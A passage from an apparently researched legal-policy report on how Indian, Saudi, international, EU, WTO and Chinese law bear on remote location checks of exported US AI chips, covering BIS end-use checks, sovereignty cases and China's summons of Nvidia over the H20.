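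A stricter Indian rule on access, section 70 of the Information Technology Act, lets the government declare a computer that supports critical infrastructure a "protected system". Anyone who accesses it without authorization faces up to ten years in prison. If the government declared an AI cluster protected, the operator's consent might not be enough to permit a ping. India's Official Secrets Act could also pose a risk to anyone collecting information about defense sites, though applying it to a commercial data center in Mumbai would be far-fetched.

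Saudi Arabia has had the strictest localization rules of the three. Its 2018 cybersecurity controls required government bodies and critical infrastructure operators to host and store information "inside the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia". A 2024 revision relaxed this requirement, but separate cloud rules have restricted the transfer of sensitive government content. Those rules apply to what customers put in the cloud, so they probably would not cover a processor's identifier and approximate location.

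A 2011 Saudi law on classified information is a bigger risk for state projects. It sets prison terms of up to 20 years for disclosing official information whose release would harm the state's security or interests, and it can apply to employees of companies in which the state owns a share. A technician at a state-owned data center who sent its chip inventory to Washington without the Saudi government's permission could face prosecution.

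| Rule | Type | Likely effect on a ping record |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's Decree 53 | Local copy | Little, because it concerns user data and a second copy may go abroad |
| Vietnam's Data Law | Risk assessment; approval for core data | Serious only if the chips' location is on an official list |
| India's CERT-In order | Local copy or prompt access | The data center must keep its log, but the designer may have one too |
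| India's protected systems | Ban on unauthorized access | Could make the ping itself a crime |
| Saudi cloud rules | Ban on some transfers of government content | Little, unless the record includes customers' content |
| Saudi classified information law | Ban on disclosure | Could block reports from state-run sites |

### TechNet's prediction

TechNet predicts that "the mere perception" of US visibility into a country's infrastructure could prompt localization laws. No government appears to have said it would respond to location checks this way, apart from China, which has challenged Nvidia over alleged tracking.

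The prediction has some historical support. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013, Brazil's government proposed making internet companies store Brazilians' data locally, though it dropped the idea the next year. CSIS compares chip checks to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of worries about US control through its software. The F-35 example supports a narrower version of TechNet's argument, since those governments reconsidered a purchase but did not pass a localization law.

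Governments that badly want American chips, however, seem willing to accept a good deal of American oversight, at least while there are few alternatives. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and the Saudi state-backed Humain, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies accepted. Saudi Arabia had also published a draft law in April 2025 that would let some data centers in the country operate under another country's law.

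New localization laws would also be a clumsy way to block location checks. Even if a country required every ping record to stay on a local server, the chip designer could still learn the result unless the country also banned the signal or the report. Vietnam's prime minister could instead add chip inventories to the country's list of important data, and India's government could declare a cluster protected by publishing a notice. Neither step would need a new statute, and an exporter might have only a few days to stop its pings.

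## Checking goods on another country's territory

International law gives the United States more freedom to regulate exported chips than to check on them abroad. The United States can arguably forbid a Malaysian company from reselling a controlled chip to China, but it may not send officials into a data center in Johor without Malaysia's consent. A remote ping is harder to classify because governments disagree about when a signal sent from abroad infringes their sovereignty. No international court appears to have ruled on such a ping, so the closest legal authorities concern ships, mail and export bans.

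### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. The leading case on this distinction began in August 1926, when a French mail steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, and a criminal court there convicted him. France argued that Turkey could not prosecute him unless a rule of international law permitted it.

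The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that a state acting at home may apply its law to events abroad unless some rule forbids it. But a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it.

The court gave an example that is close to an end-use check. A warship would violate international law if it sent an officer aboard a foreign merchant ship on the high seas to investigate a collision, even if the officer only gathered evidence, because a ship there counts as the territory of the country whose flag it flies.

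Later practice has narrowed a state's freedom to make rules for people abroad. According to Voetelink's *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (2022), a state now needs a genuine connection to what it regulates, such as the nationality of the people involved or a threat to its own security. A state still may not enforce its rules abroad without the host state's consent.

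### Whether US law follows the chip

Under the EAR, a chip remains subject to US control after it leaves the country, or, in the words of US agency guidance quoted by Avellar and Grunewald, "The law follows the goods". A company in Johor that reexports an American server to Shenzhen without a license breaks US law, even if it has never done business in the United States. BIS can fine the company from Washington, and the Justice Department can indict its managers and ask Malaysia to extradite them. Neither agency can seize the company's bank account in Kuala Lumpur without Malaysian help.

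The United States makes a broader claim over chips made in Taiwan from an American design. Its foreign direct product rules cover certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if the goods never enter the United States. *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, a post on a blog about conflicts between legal systems, argues that applying these rules to foreign companies abroad appears to violate international law.

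*Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, mainly criticizes rules that restrict almost any product going to certain blacklisted companies, including old laptops and cars. It considers controls on specific sensitive items, including the rule for advanced computing chips, much easier to defend. Those controls would rest on the protective principle, which lets a state make rules against foreign conduct that threatens its security.

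The protective principle traditionally covers acts such as espionage and counterfeiting a country's currency, which almost every country treats as crimes. Reselling a server is ordinary business in most places. The United States can argue that an advanced chip in a Chinese military laboratory threatens its security more than a forged banknote does, but other governments have not clearly accepted extending the principle to chip resales.

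### The Soviet pipeline dispute

The most serious fight over these claims was in 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted to delay a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June it expanded a ban on exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban now also covered foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and foreign products made with American technical data. Foreign companies also needed US permission to reexport American machinery.

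The European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, called the rules unlawful in their *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982). They argued that goods and technology "do not have any nationality", and cited court decisions from Hong Kong and Antwerp to show that US jurisdiction ends once American goods have been unloaded in another country. They also objected that the rules disrupted contracts that were free of US restrictions when companies signed them. A company in Frankfurt that bought a server could make a similar complaint if the US government ordered location checks on the server two years later.

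A Dutch court soon had to decide whether a company could rely on the American ban. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, a summary for law students, a French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, from Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent. The geophones were to be delivered to the Soviet Union, and Sensor refused to deliver them because of the embargo.

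On September 17, 1982, the president of the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. According to the case report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), the judge found that the ban was not justified by the parent's nationality, the protection of US interests or the sale's effects in the United States. Sensor was a Dutch company, and the judge saw no direct harm inside the United States from its sale of goods that did not come from there.

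*Sensor* is a weaker precedent against chip controls than it first appears. The judge rejected the US claim that American ownership gave it control over a Dutch company, but did not have to decide whether US law applies to American products abroad. The Europeans had also rejected the claim that it does, but in a diplomatic protest rather than a court ruling.

President Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982, after Britain and France had told companies to honor their contracts, but the United States did not give up its legal position. It has a better argument today because BIS bases its chip controls expressly on national security. The 1982 ban rested on the foreign policy section of the export control law, and the Europeans pointed out that the United States had not claimed to be protecting its national security.

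Allies now cooperate with many US controls, but mostly through their own laws. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* reports that the Netherlands introduced licensing for some chipmaking equipment in June 2023 under a public security provision of EU law. Japan announced plans the same year to control 23 types of equipment under a 1949 statute. No ally has a real equivalent of the US foreign direct product rules. When the United States widened those rules for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, which avoided a repeat of the 1982 dispute but left the underlying disagreement unresolved.

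### How end-use checks work

US officials can carry out end-use checks abroad because host governments allow them to. BIS staff use shipping records, license files and intelligence reports to choose which shipments to check, and an export control officer then visits the customer. BIS rates the result favorable, unfavorable or unverified. An unverified rating means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the customer could not be found or refused to let the officer in.

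The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 1,786 took place after shipment. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates conducted about 88% of the total. According to a bill before the U.S. Congress, there were only 11 such officers in 2025, which would mean an average of nearly 150 checks each.

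BIS is very unlikely to visit a given shipment after export. From fiscal years 2020 to 2024, it selected 642 of more than 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or about one in 14,600. Most of these exports were presumably harmless, so BIS probably selected a larger share of sensitive items. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts to Combat* (2026) also found that 23 of the 642 checks never took place, and that BIS managers did not know this until the auditors told them. In 13 other cases, BIS failed to put Chinese companies with bad results on its internal watch list.

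Permission from the host government does not give the officer a right to search. If the manager of a data center in Johor refuses to unlock a rack, the officer has to leave it locked and report the refusal. Only Malaysian officials, acting under Malaysian law, can force it open.

A private auditor may still need official permission to inspect goods abroad. Under Article 271 of Switzerland's criminal code, anyone, including a private individual, who performs an official task for a foreign state on Swiss soil without authorization can go to prison for up to three years. An auditor would need legal advice before inspecting a Zurich data center to satisfy BIS, even if the owner cooperated fully.

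Avellar and Grunewald's plan to have owners send selected chips to a US embassy or consulate would raise a similar issue. They suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. US officials would be examining evidence of a possible offense under US law on the host state's territory, so BIS would be wise to get the host government's agreement first.

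### When a government blocks a check

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been able to punish a company because its government will not allow a check. In *Revisions to the Unverified List*, BIS (2022) explained that some checks fail because officials abroad ignore requests or refuse to schedule visits in time. It named 31 companies and institutions in China whose legitimacy it could not confirm.

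The Unverified List is milder than the Entity List. A company on the Unverified List cannot receive goods under exceptions to US licensing rules, and must sign a statement before receiving other controlled goods that need no license. BIS can add a company to the list without evidence of wrongdoing.

Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022) describes the timetable set by a policy memorandum issued with the 2022 rule. If the host government still prevents a check 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After 60 more days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

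The threat seems to have had some effect. A law firm's alert, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*, reports that BIS later removed 27 organizations from the Unverified List after verifying them. China, which requires its own officials' approval for such visits, had evidently let some go ahead. But BIS has kept using the list, adding 18 more organizations in April 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily.

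The policy fits the *Lotus* rule because BIS makes the listing in Washington and only restricts who may receive goods under US control. It can still be harsh on companies. If Malaysia's government blocked an inspection in Johor, an honest data center operator could lose its supply of American chips in about four months.

BIS might apply the same policy to a country that banned pings. The regulation gives a blocked end-use check as only one example of a "sustained lack of cooperation" by a government that keeps BIS from determining whether a company is complying. A law against answering location checks could be another. The company could reply that BIS could still find out through visits, which its government allowed.

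### Whether a ping is enforcement abroad

Sending a message into another country can sometimes infringe its sovereignty, even when, as with a ping, nobody crosses the border. In *FTC v. Compagnie de Saint-Gobain-Pont-à-Mousson* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress had not authorized the Federal Trade Commission to mail a subpoena to a company in France. The court reasoned that delivering a compulsory order on foreign soil is itself an exercise of state power there, whereas delivering a notice is fairly harmless.

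A ping orders nobody to do anything. It does, however, cause a machine in the host state to produce evidence for a possible US investigation. Whether that is an exercise of power in the host state's territory depends partly on how one thinks sovereignty applies to computer networks, and governments have published conflicting views:

- Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law contains no specific ban on cyber activity that infringes sovereignty, beyond the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs. A ping would almost certainly be lawful on this view.
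- Germany said in 2021 that sovereignty is a binding rule, but that negligible effects do not violate it. A ping that takes a few milliseconds of a server's time should pass.
- France said in 2019 that another state's unauthorized entry into French computer systems may violate its sovereignty.
- The African Union said in 2024 that a state acts unlawfully if it gains unauthorized access to computer systems on another's territory, and that no minimum amount of harm is necessary.

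These statements mainly concern hacking, and a chip's reply to an expected message is much less intrusive. The French and African positions also leave open whose authorization counts. A data center can agree to share information about its own server, but it cannot waive its government's rights.

Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States and most European countries have joined, allows investigators in one member country to obtain computer data stored in another if someone legally entitled to disclose the data voluntarily consents. The treaty concerns specific criminal investigations, so it would not clearly authorize weekly checks on 50,000 chips. Still, it shows that many governments accept an owner's consent as sufficient for some remote evidence gathering.

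A ping that BIS sends from its own server carries the most risk. The sender is plainly a US agency, the purpose is enforcement, and the host government may not know about it. BIS's case is much stronger if the chip's owner agreed to the check and the reply contains only a signature and a time. Without the owner's agreement, the ping would look more like the officer's investigation in the *Lotus* example.

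If Nvidia sends the ping from California because a US regulation requires it, the United States is mainly regulating an American company at home. Under international law, a state is normally responsible for private conduct only if the state instructed, directed or controlled that conduct. A general duty to check every chip once a week probably does not meet that test, although a US court might well treat the same pings as government action under the Fourth Amendment. The United States could be responsible under international law if a BIS agent told Nvidia to ping a particular server in Kuala Lumpur.

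The sovereignty objection is weakest when a chip is pinged under a service contract that the data center wanted. Nvidia would then be a supplier checking its customer's equipment, and a later report to BIS would not turn the earlier pings into acts of the US government. But the host government could still regulate or ban the service. And if Washington pressed suppliers to put such terms in every contract, other governments might revive an argument that the European Communities made in 1982 against clauses in which private companies promised to obey US export rules. The Communities argued that governments should not use such clauses to get around the limits on their jurisdiction, and that a company's promise could not stop its government from protesting.

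Landmark servers create a separate problem because they have to be fairly close to the chips. A server in Singapore that pings a data center in Johor involves two host states, Singapore and Malaysia. A company that places the server in a commercial building in Singapore needs little more than a lease. But if BIS runs the server, US officials have installed investigative equipment in Singapore, and they should ask Singapore's government first.

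### Location records already stored abroad

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires providers of communications, storage and computing services under US jurisdiction to hand over data they already control in response to a valid US order, even if the data is on a server abroad. An American cloud company could not withhold a log just because it was stored in Dublin.

The CLOUD Act may not cover a chip designer that offers no communications or remote computing service. But US courts have long ordered companies to produce ordinary business records they control abroad, after weighing any conflict with foreign law. Storing ping results in Singapore would therefore do little to shield Nvidia from having to produce them. Neither the Act nor the courts' older rule gives BIS the power to create a new record by contacting someone else's machine.

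The US government regards such an order as enforcement at home, because it binds a company that US courts can punish. Other governments may see it as a way to take evidence from their territory without asking, and this concern is one reason the EU limits foreign access to data. The CLOUD Act lets the United States reduce these conflicts through agreements like those it has made with Britain and Australia, but these agreements cover serious crime and would not support routine reporting of chip locations.

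### Host states that have acted themselves

A host government can stop a truck at its own border or search a warehouse, which BIS cannot do there. On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance US AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, needed a permit. The ministry relied on the "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which can cover goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. It told companies to give it at least 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item that they knew or reasonably suspected would be misused.

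The rule makes it easier for Malaysian officials to act against smugglers without enforcing American law. A company that sends servers from Johor to Shenzhen without the permit may be breaking Malaysian law, whether or not Malaysia accepts the US claim to control reexports. But the ministry's announcement covered only exports, transshipment and transit. A company could still sell the servers to a Chinese-owned data center in Johor without this permit, and the rule does not require anyone to check where chips are after they arrive.

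In October 2025 Malaysia also signed a trade agreement with the United States that includes commitments on export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security says recent US trade agreements require several countries to align with US controls and coordinate on enforcement. Such an agreement could be the basis for joint inspections. Because a general promise to coordinate is not consent to every location ping or site visit, the two governments would do better to specify who may check what.

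Singapore has been more explicit about the limits of its help. Its government told parliament in February 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but expected companies to consider those that affected their business. Later that month prosecutors charged three men under Singapore's own fraud law for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. In a case like that, a ping showing that a server had left the country could help the police even though they were not enforcing a US rule.

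BIS lists its partnership agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia among its 2025 achievements, and says they allow investment in advanced chips under "strong security conditions". Its summary does not mention pings or inspections. If the two governments agreed to specific checks, nobody could reasonably claim that the checks violated their sovereignty, since a state can consent to conduct that would otherwise be unlawful.

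In its earlier study of the Chip Security Act, CSIS recommended sharing data and conducting joint investigations with customs and export control authorities in diversion hubs such as Malaysia and the UAE. This cooperation would help where location checks are weakest. For example, if a chip in Johor stopped responding to location checks, a Malaysian officer could visit the same afternoon and would have the legal power to inspect the inside of the building.

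### The EU's blocking regulation

A blocking law forbids people or companies from complying with certain foreign laws. The EU's version, Regulation 2271/96, applies only to foreign laws listed in its annex. EU companies need the European Commission's permission to comply with those laws, and they can sue to recover losses the laws cause them. EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws.

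The EU adopted the regulation in 1996, mainly in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU later expanded the list to cover the Iran sanctions that President Trump reinstated (Kneppelhout, *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure*, 2021). Neither ECRA nor the EAR is on the list, so the regulation does not stop a data center in Frankfurt from answering a location check or reporting a missing chip to BIS, though EU privacy and data laws may restrict what it sends.

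The Commission could add a US chip-tracking law to the annex, unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's highest court held that the prohibition on complying with listed laws applies even if no US authority has ordered the company to comply. A Frankfurt operator would therefore need the Commission's permission to accept pings because of the listed law, but might lose its supply of chips if it refused them. The EU would probably hesitate to impose that choice on companies that badly want American hardware, especially while some of its members have their own controls on chipmaking equipment.

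### World Trade Organization law

A government could also complain that location checks restrict trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods, generally bans export restrictions other than duties and taxes. A rule that no chip may leave the United States without a location mechanism would arguably be such a restriction.

The United States would rely on the GATT's security exception, which allows a member to take action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The US government maintains that no WTO panel may second-guess its use of the exception. But in a 2019 ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit, a panel held that it could check whether the required circumstances existed and whether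 a government was invoking the exception in good faith.

*Out of Control* argues that the US government has weakened its claim to good faith by bargaining with its export controls. In 2025, as part of a deal with China, the government suspended a rule that extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed firms. The criticism is fair for that rule, but a location check on advanced chips is easier to connect to security because it covers a narrow class of products and is meant to detect their diversion.

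In December 2022, China opened a WTO case against the US chip controls (DS615) by requesting consultations, the first step in a dispute. The case does not concern location checks and appears never to have reached a panel. Even a ruling for China might change little, because the United States could appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019. The case would then remain undecided.

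## Chinese law and chips that report their location

No Chinese law specifically bans a chip that answers location checks, but authorities could use several laws to stop the checks. A company in China that gave the results to US investigators without permission would probably break at least one of these laws. No Chinese court appears to have considered the question. The closest thing to a test came in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking features in its H20 chip.

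Chinese law matters to location checks even though US controls aim to keep the best chips out of China. BIS licenses some sales to China, Chinese companies run data centers abroad, and a chip smuggled into China would answer a ping from inside the country.

### Chips that may go to China

Since January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered applications to sell some fairly advanced chips to China case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H200, its older H20, and AMD's MI325X fall under both limits. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both, so BIS presumes that it will refuse a license. Some weaker chips need no license.

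An applicant must certify that the sale will not delay orders from US customers and that no military user will get the chips or remote access to them. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and list any intended cloud customers headquartered in China, Russia and several other places. The rule does not require location checks, but BIS intends to confirm the certifications using "any methods it deems appropriate", which could include a ping.

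The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to license applications to send the chips to China from a third country, transfer them within China, or send them to a Chinese company's data center outside China.

The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China has held back most of the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China allowed the first deliveries in August. Most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia told investors that month that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in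 the latest quarter and had stopped shipping them, but it gave no reason for stopping.

US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. China's Cybersecurity Law applies to activity "within" the People's Republic, a term that excludes Hong Kong, according to a translator's note from CSET. BIS would therefore treat an H200 running in a Hong Kong data center as being in China, but the chip would be largely beyond the mainland's cybersecurity rules.

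BIS also controls what Chinese companies buy abroad. In May 2026 it confirmed that its license requirement covers their foreign subsidiaries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains. Under a new rule that followed on November 19, sellers now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H200s) to Chinese-headquartered companies.

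The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for sales to qualifying US-headquartered customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can now make location checks a condition of those licenses, including for Malaysia and Singapore, where most sales used to need no license.

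### The H20 summons

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US limits on chip sales to China. The US government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned the public that foreign chips might contain deliberate "backdoors", and ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia.

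The CAC noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. According to Xinhua (2025), the state news agency, it also said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies "have matured". The CAC did not name the experts or offer evidence that the H20 contained either feature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

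The regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law when it summoned Nvidia, but gave no article numbers. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) identifies the likely provisions, each of which lets officials summon a company over a serious risk. A summons is not normally a penalty. The provisions cover network operators, data processing and the handling of personal information, and a chip with a dormant feature does not clearly fall under any of them. The Cybersecurity Law's rule on product security would have been a more natural basis.

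According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia replied the same day, saying its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them". A few days later Nvidia denied building in kill switches or spyware, and defended diagnostic software that runs "with the user's knowledge and consent".

These denials did not address whether the H20 could support a location check. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the encryption key needed for such a check. But someone would still have to write the software and set up the landmark servers. The CAC was right that the technology was close to ready, but it published no evidence that the H20 was tracking anyone.

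Pressure on Nvidia continued after the summons, but less and less of it concerned tracking. In August 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Gordon's *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (2025) noted that Chinese officials found in September that Nvidia had violated antitrust law. Days later the CAC told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). In 2026 Beijing limited H200 imports while trying to reduce its dependence on US technology.

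Chinese companies had been buying the H20 since 2023, so Chen, in *For Nvidia*, interpreted the summons as a political signal to a domestic audience. Later events fit that interpretation. Beijing would probably have favored Chinese chips even if no American lawmaker had proposed tracking, so the episode is only modest evidence for TechNet's prediction that location checks would cause a backlash. It does show that a bill in Congress can give a foreign regulator a reason to act before any chip has the feature.

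The CAC appears never to have published a conclusion about the H20 or opened a formal cybersecurity review of it. Such a review can do a company much more damage. In 2023 the regulator failed Micron, an American memory chip maker, after a 51-day review, and operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying its products.

### Product security under the Cybersecurity Law

China amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 1, 2026, to raise fines and widen the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The maximum fine is now 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The amendment also renumbered most of the law's articles.

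Article 24, formerly Article 22, forbids providers of network products to install "malicious programs". Providers must fix security flaws promptly and report them to users and the authorities. If a product collects information about its users, the provider must say so openly and get their consent. This duty is not limited to personal data, so it could cover the identifiers and approximate locations of a company's chips. A hidden location feature would almost certainly violate the article, but one that the buyer knowingly accepted probably would not, although the law does not define "malicious program" and the regulator has plenty of room to interpret it.

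Under 2021 rules, providers in China must report a newly discovered flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days. If Nvidia learned that owners could fake a chip's location, it might have to tell the Chinese government before it had repaired the system that BIS was using to find smuggled chips.

Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and telecommunications networks, must also undergo a national security review when they buy products that might affect national security (Article 37). They must store personal information and "important data" in mainland China and pass a security assessment before sending either abroad (Article 39), according to the official text in Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)*. A licensed chip at a state power company would therefore be much harder to ping lawfully than the same chip at a video game company.

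Article 77 applies to conduct outside China. HSF Kramer explains that it used to cover foreigners who endangered critical infrastructure but now covers any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. If the consequences are serious, the authorities can freeze the offender's assets. A harmless exchange of timed messages seems unlikely to meet that standard, but a company with offices and staff in China would not want to rely on its own reading of the law.

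### Sending location records out of China

China's Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, so it covers ping results whether or not they identify a person. The rules for most exports of business data depend on whether the record is "important data". The State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), the main regulations on network data, define this as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Data may qualify because of its subject, its region, or its precision and scale. A company does not have to apply for an export assessment on this ground unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that the data is important.

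A record that one chip is somewhere in eastern China is unlikely to qualify as important data. But if the ten approved buyers each received 100,000 H200s, the combined records would cover a million chips and show where much of China's most advanced computing power was. Chinese officials could reasonably classify those records as important data.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law is a more direct obstacle. It bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. It has no exception for trivial data or for a company's own records. A company whose violation has serious consequences can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business license.

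A Shanghai data center should therefore not email its chip inventory to a BIS enforcement agent without approval. Article 36 is harder to apply to a ping, because the chip's reply goes to a private company and the landmark server outside China creates the timing record. A Chinese regulator could still argue that the data center knew the result would reach BIS and was supplying it indirectly. That argument is stronger if the contract promises regular reports to the US government than if the designer reports only suspected violations.

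The Personal Information Protection Law, like the GDPR, does not apply to a log that concerns only a company's machines. If a log names the technician who approved a check, Article 41 forbids giving that information to foreign law enforcement without approval. Sending it to the chip designer is easier, because since 2024 most companies transferring ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year have not needed an assessment or a standard contract. A company relying on consent must still get separate consent for the transfer. The law has no general "legitimate interests" basis like the one a company might use in Europe, and a company cannot safely rely on a duty under US law instead. The maximum fine is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue.

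### Mapping and espionage

Article 8 of China's Surveying and Mapping Law requires foreigners to get approval and work with a Chinese partner before surveying in China. Surveying includes measuring the position of man-made structures on the ground. In 2022 the natural resources ministry applied the law to connected cars that collect their own coordinates and those of nearby roads. By analogy, an inspector who took photographs with precise coordinates at a Chinese data center might need approval. The law is unlikely to cover a ping that places a server within several hundred kilometers of a landmark, because the ping doesn't map anything.

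The Counter-Espionage Law, which China broadened in 2023, is less predictable. Under Article 4, espionage includes obtaining documents or data "related to national security or interests" for foreigners, even if they are not state secrets. It also includes intrusions into the networks of government bodies and critical infrastructure.

A list of chips at a military research institute could easily count as a state secret or intelligence, though the approximate location of an online retailer's servers should not. The employee who sent such a list would be in more danger than the American company that received it. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, illegally supplying state secrets or intelligence abroad normally carries a sentence of five to ten years, and up to life in especially serious cases. Article 113 allows the death penalty if the harm to the state is especially grave. BIS's rule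 for the H200 excludes military users, so licensed chips should seldom raise this problem, but smuggled chips might.

### Laws against obeying foreign law

China also has laws that penalize companies for obeying other countries' restrictions. Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) forbids anyone to carry out or help carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" by a foreign state against Chinese citizens or organizations. An injured party can sue in a Chinese court. A data center would have trouble suing over a location ping it had agreed to, but it would have a stronger case if Nvidia stopped repairing the data center's servers after a ping went unanswered.

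The Commerce Ministry's blocking rules of January 2021 are narrower. They cover foreign laws that improperly restrict business between Chinese parties and parties in third countries, as Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains. That description fits a US ban on a Shanghai company reselling its servers to a buyer in Pakistan, but it doesn't fit a location check between an American supplier and its Shanghai customer, at least on its own.

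State Council Decree 835 took effect in April 2026. It applies to foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the rights of its citizens and organizations, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). The government can formally identify such a measure, prohibit compliance with it, and put offenders on a "malicious entity list". The decree also provides civil remedies, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes the decree as mostly an expansion of tools that China has been developing since 2020.

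The Commerce Ministry has since issued its first blocking order, against US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. The ministry had held the power to issue such orders for five years without using it, so companies now have more reason to take the threat seriously. The government does not appear to have identified a US chip rule as improper under the decree.

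A companion measure, Decree 834, could affect audits. According to RegFollower, its Articles 13 and 15 restrict supply chain investigations in China and give officials broad discretion over what counts as a violation. The decree might pose a greater risk to an auditor who traces servers through Chinese distributors' records than to a company that only sends pings.

### The 2004 understanding on visits

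US officials can visit buyers in China under an understanding the two countries' commerce departments reached in an April 2004 exchange of letters. BIS asks China's Commerce Ministry for a visit, which the ministry arranges and its own officials join. Since 2007, exporters applying to ship controlled goods worth more than $50,000 to China have also generally needed a statement from the ministry about the end user.

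The system lets BIS carry out checks, but China decides when. Long delays led BIS to adopt its 2022 policy of penalizing companies whose governments block checks. Some of the stalled visits then went ahead. The ministry's presence also gives officials who are friendly with a dishonest buyer a chance to warn the buyer.

The understanding concerns visits, so it does not clearly authorize remote checks. An exchange of letters also cannot override Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which China enacted 17 years later. But a visit arranged by the ministry has something close to the official approval that Article 36 requires. The two governments could extend the arrangement to pings by agreeing on what the record contains and who may see it. Neither appears to have proposed this.

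### A ping to Shanghai

Suppose an internet company in Shanghai buys 1,000 H200s under a BIS license. The license requires the US chip designer to ping each chip weekly from a landmark server in Seoul and tell BIS about any that stop responding. One chip responds in 15 milliseconds, which puts it within 1,500 km of Seoul if the signal traveled through fiber. That area includes Shanghai, Beijing and Tokyo.

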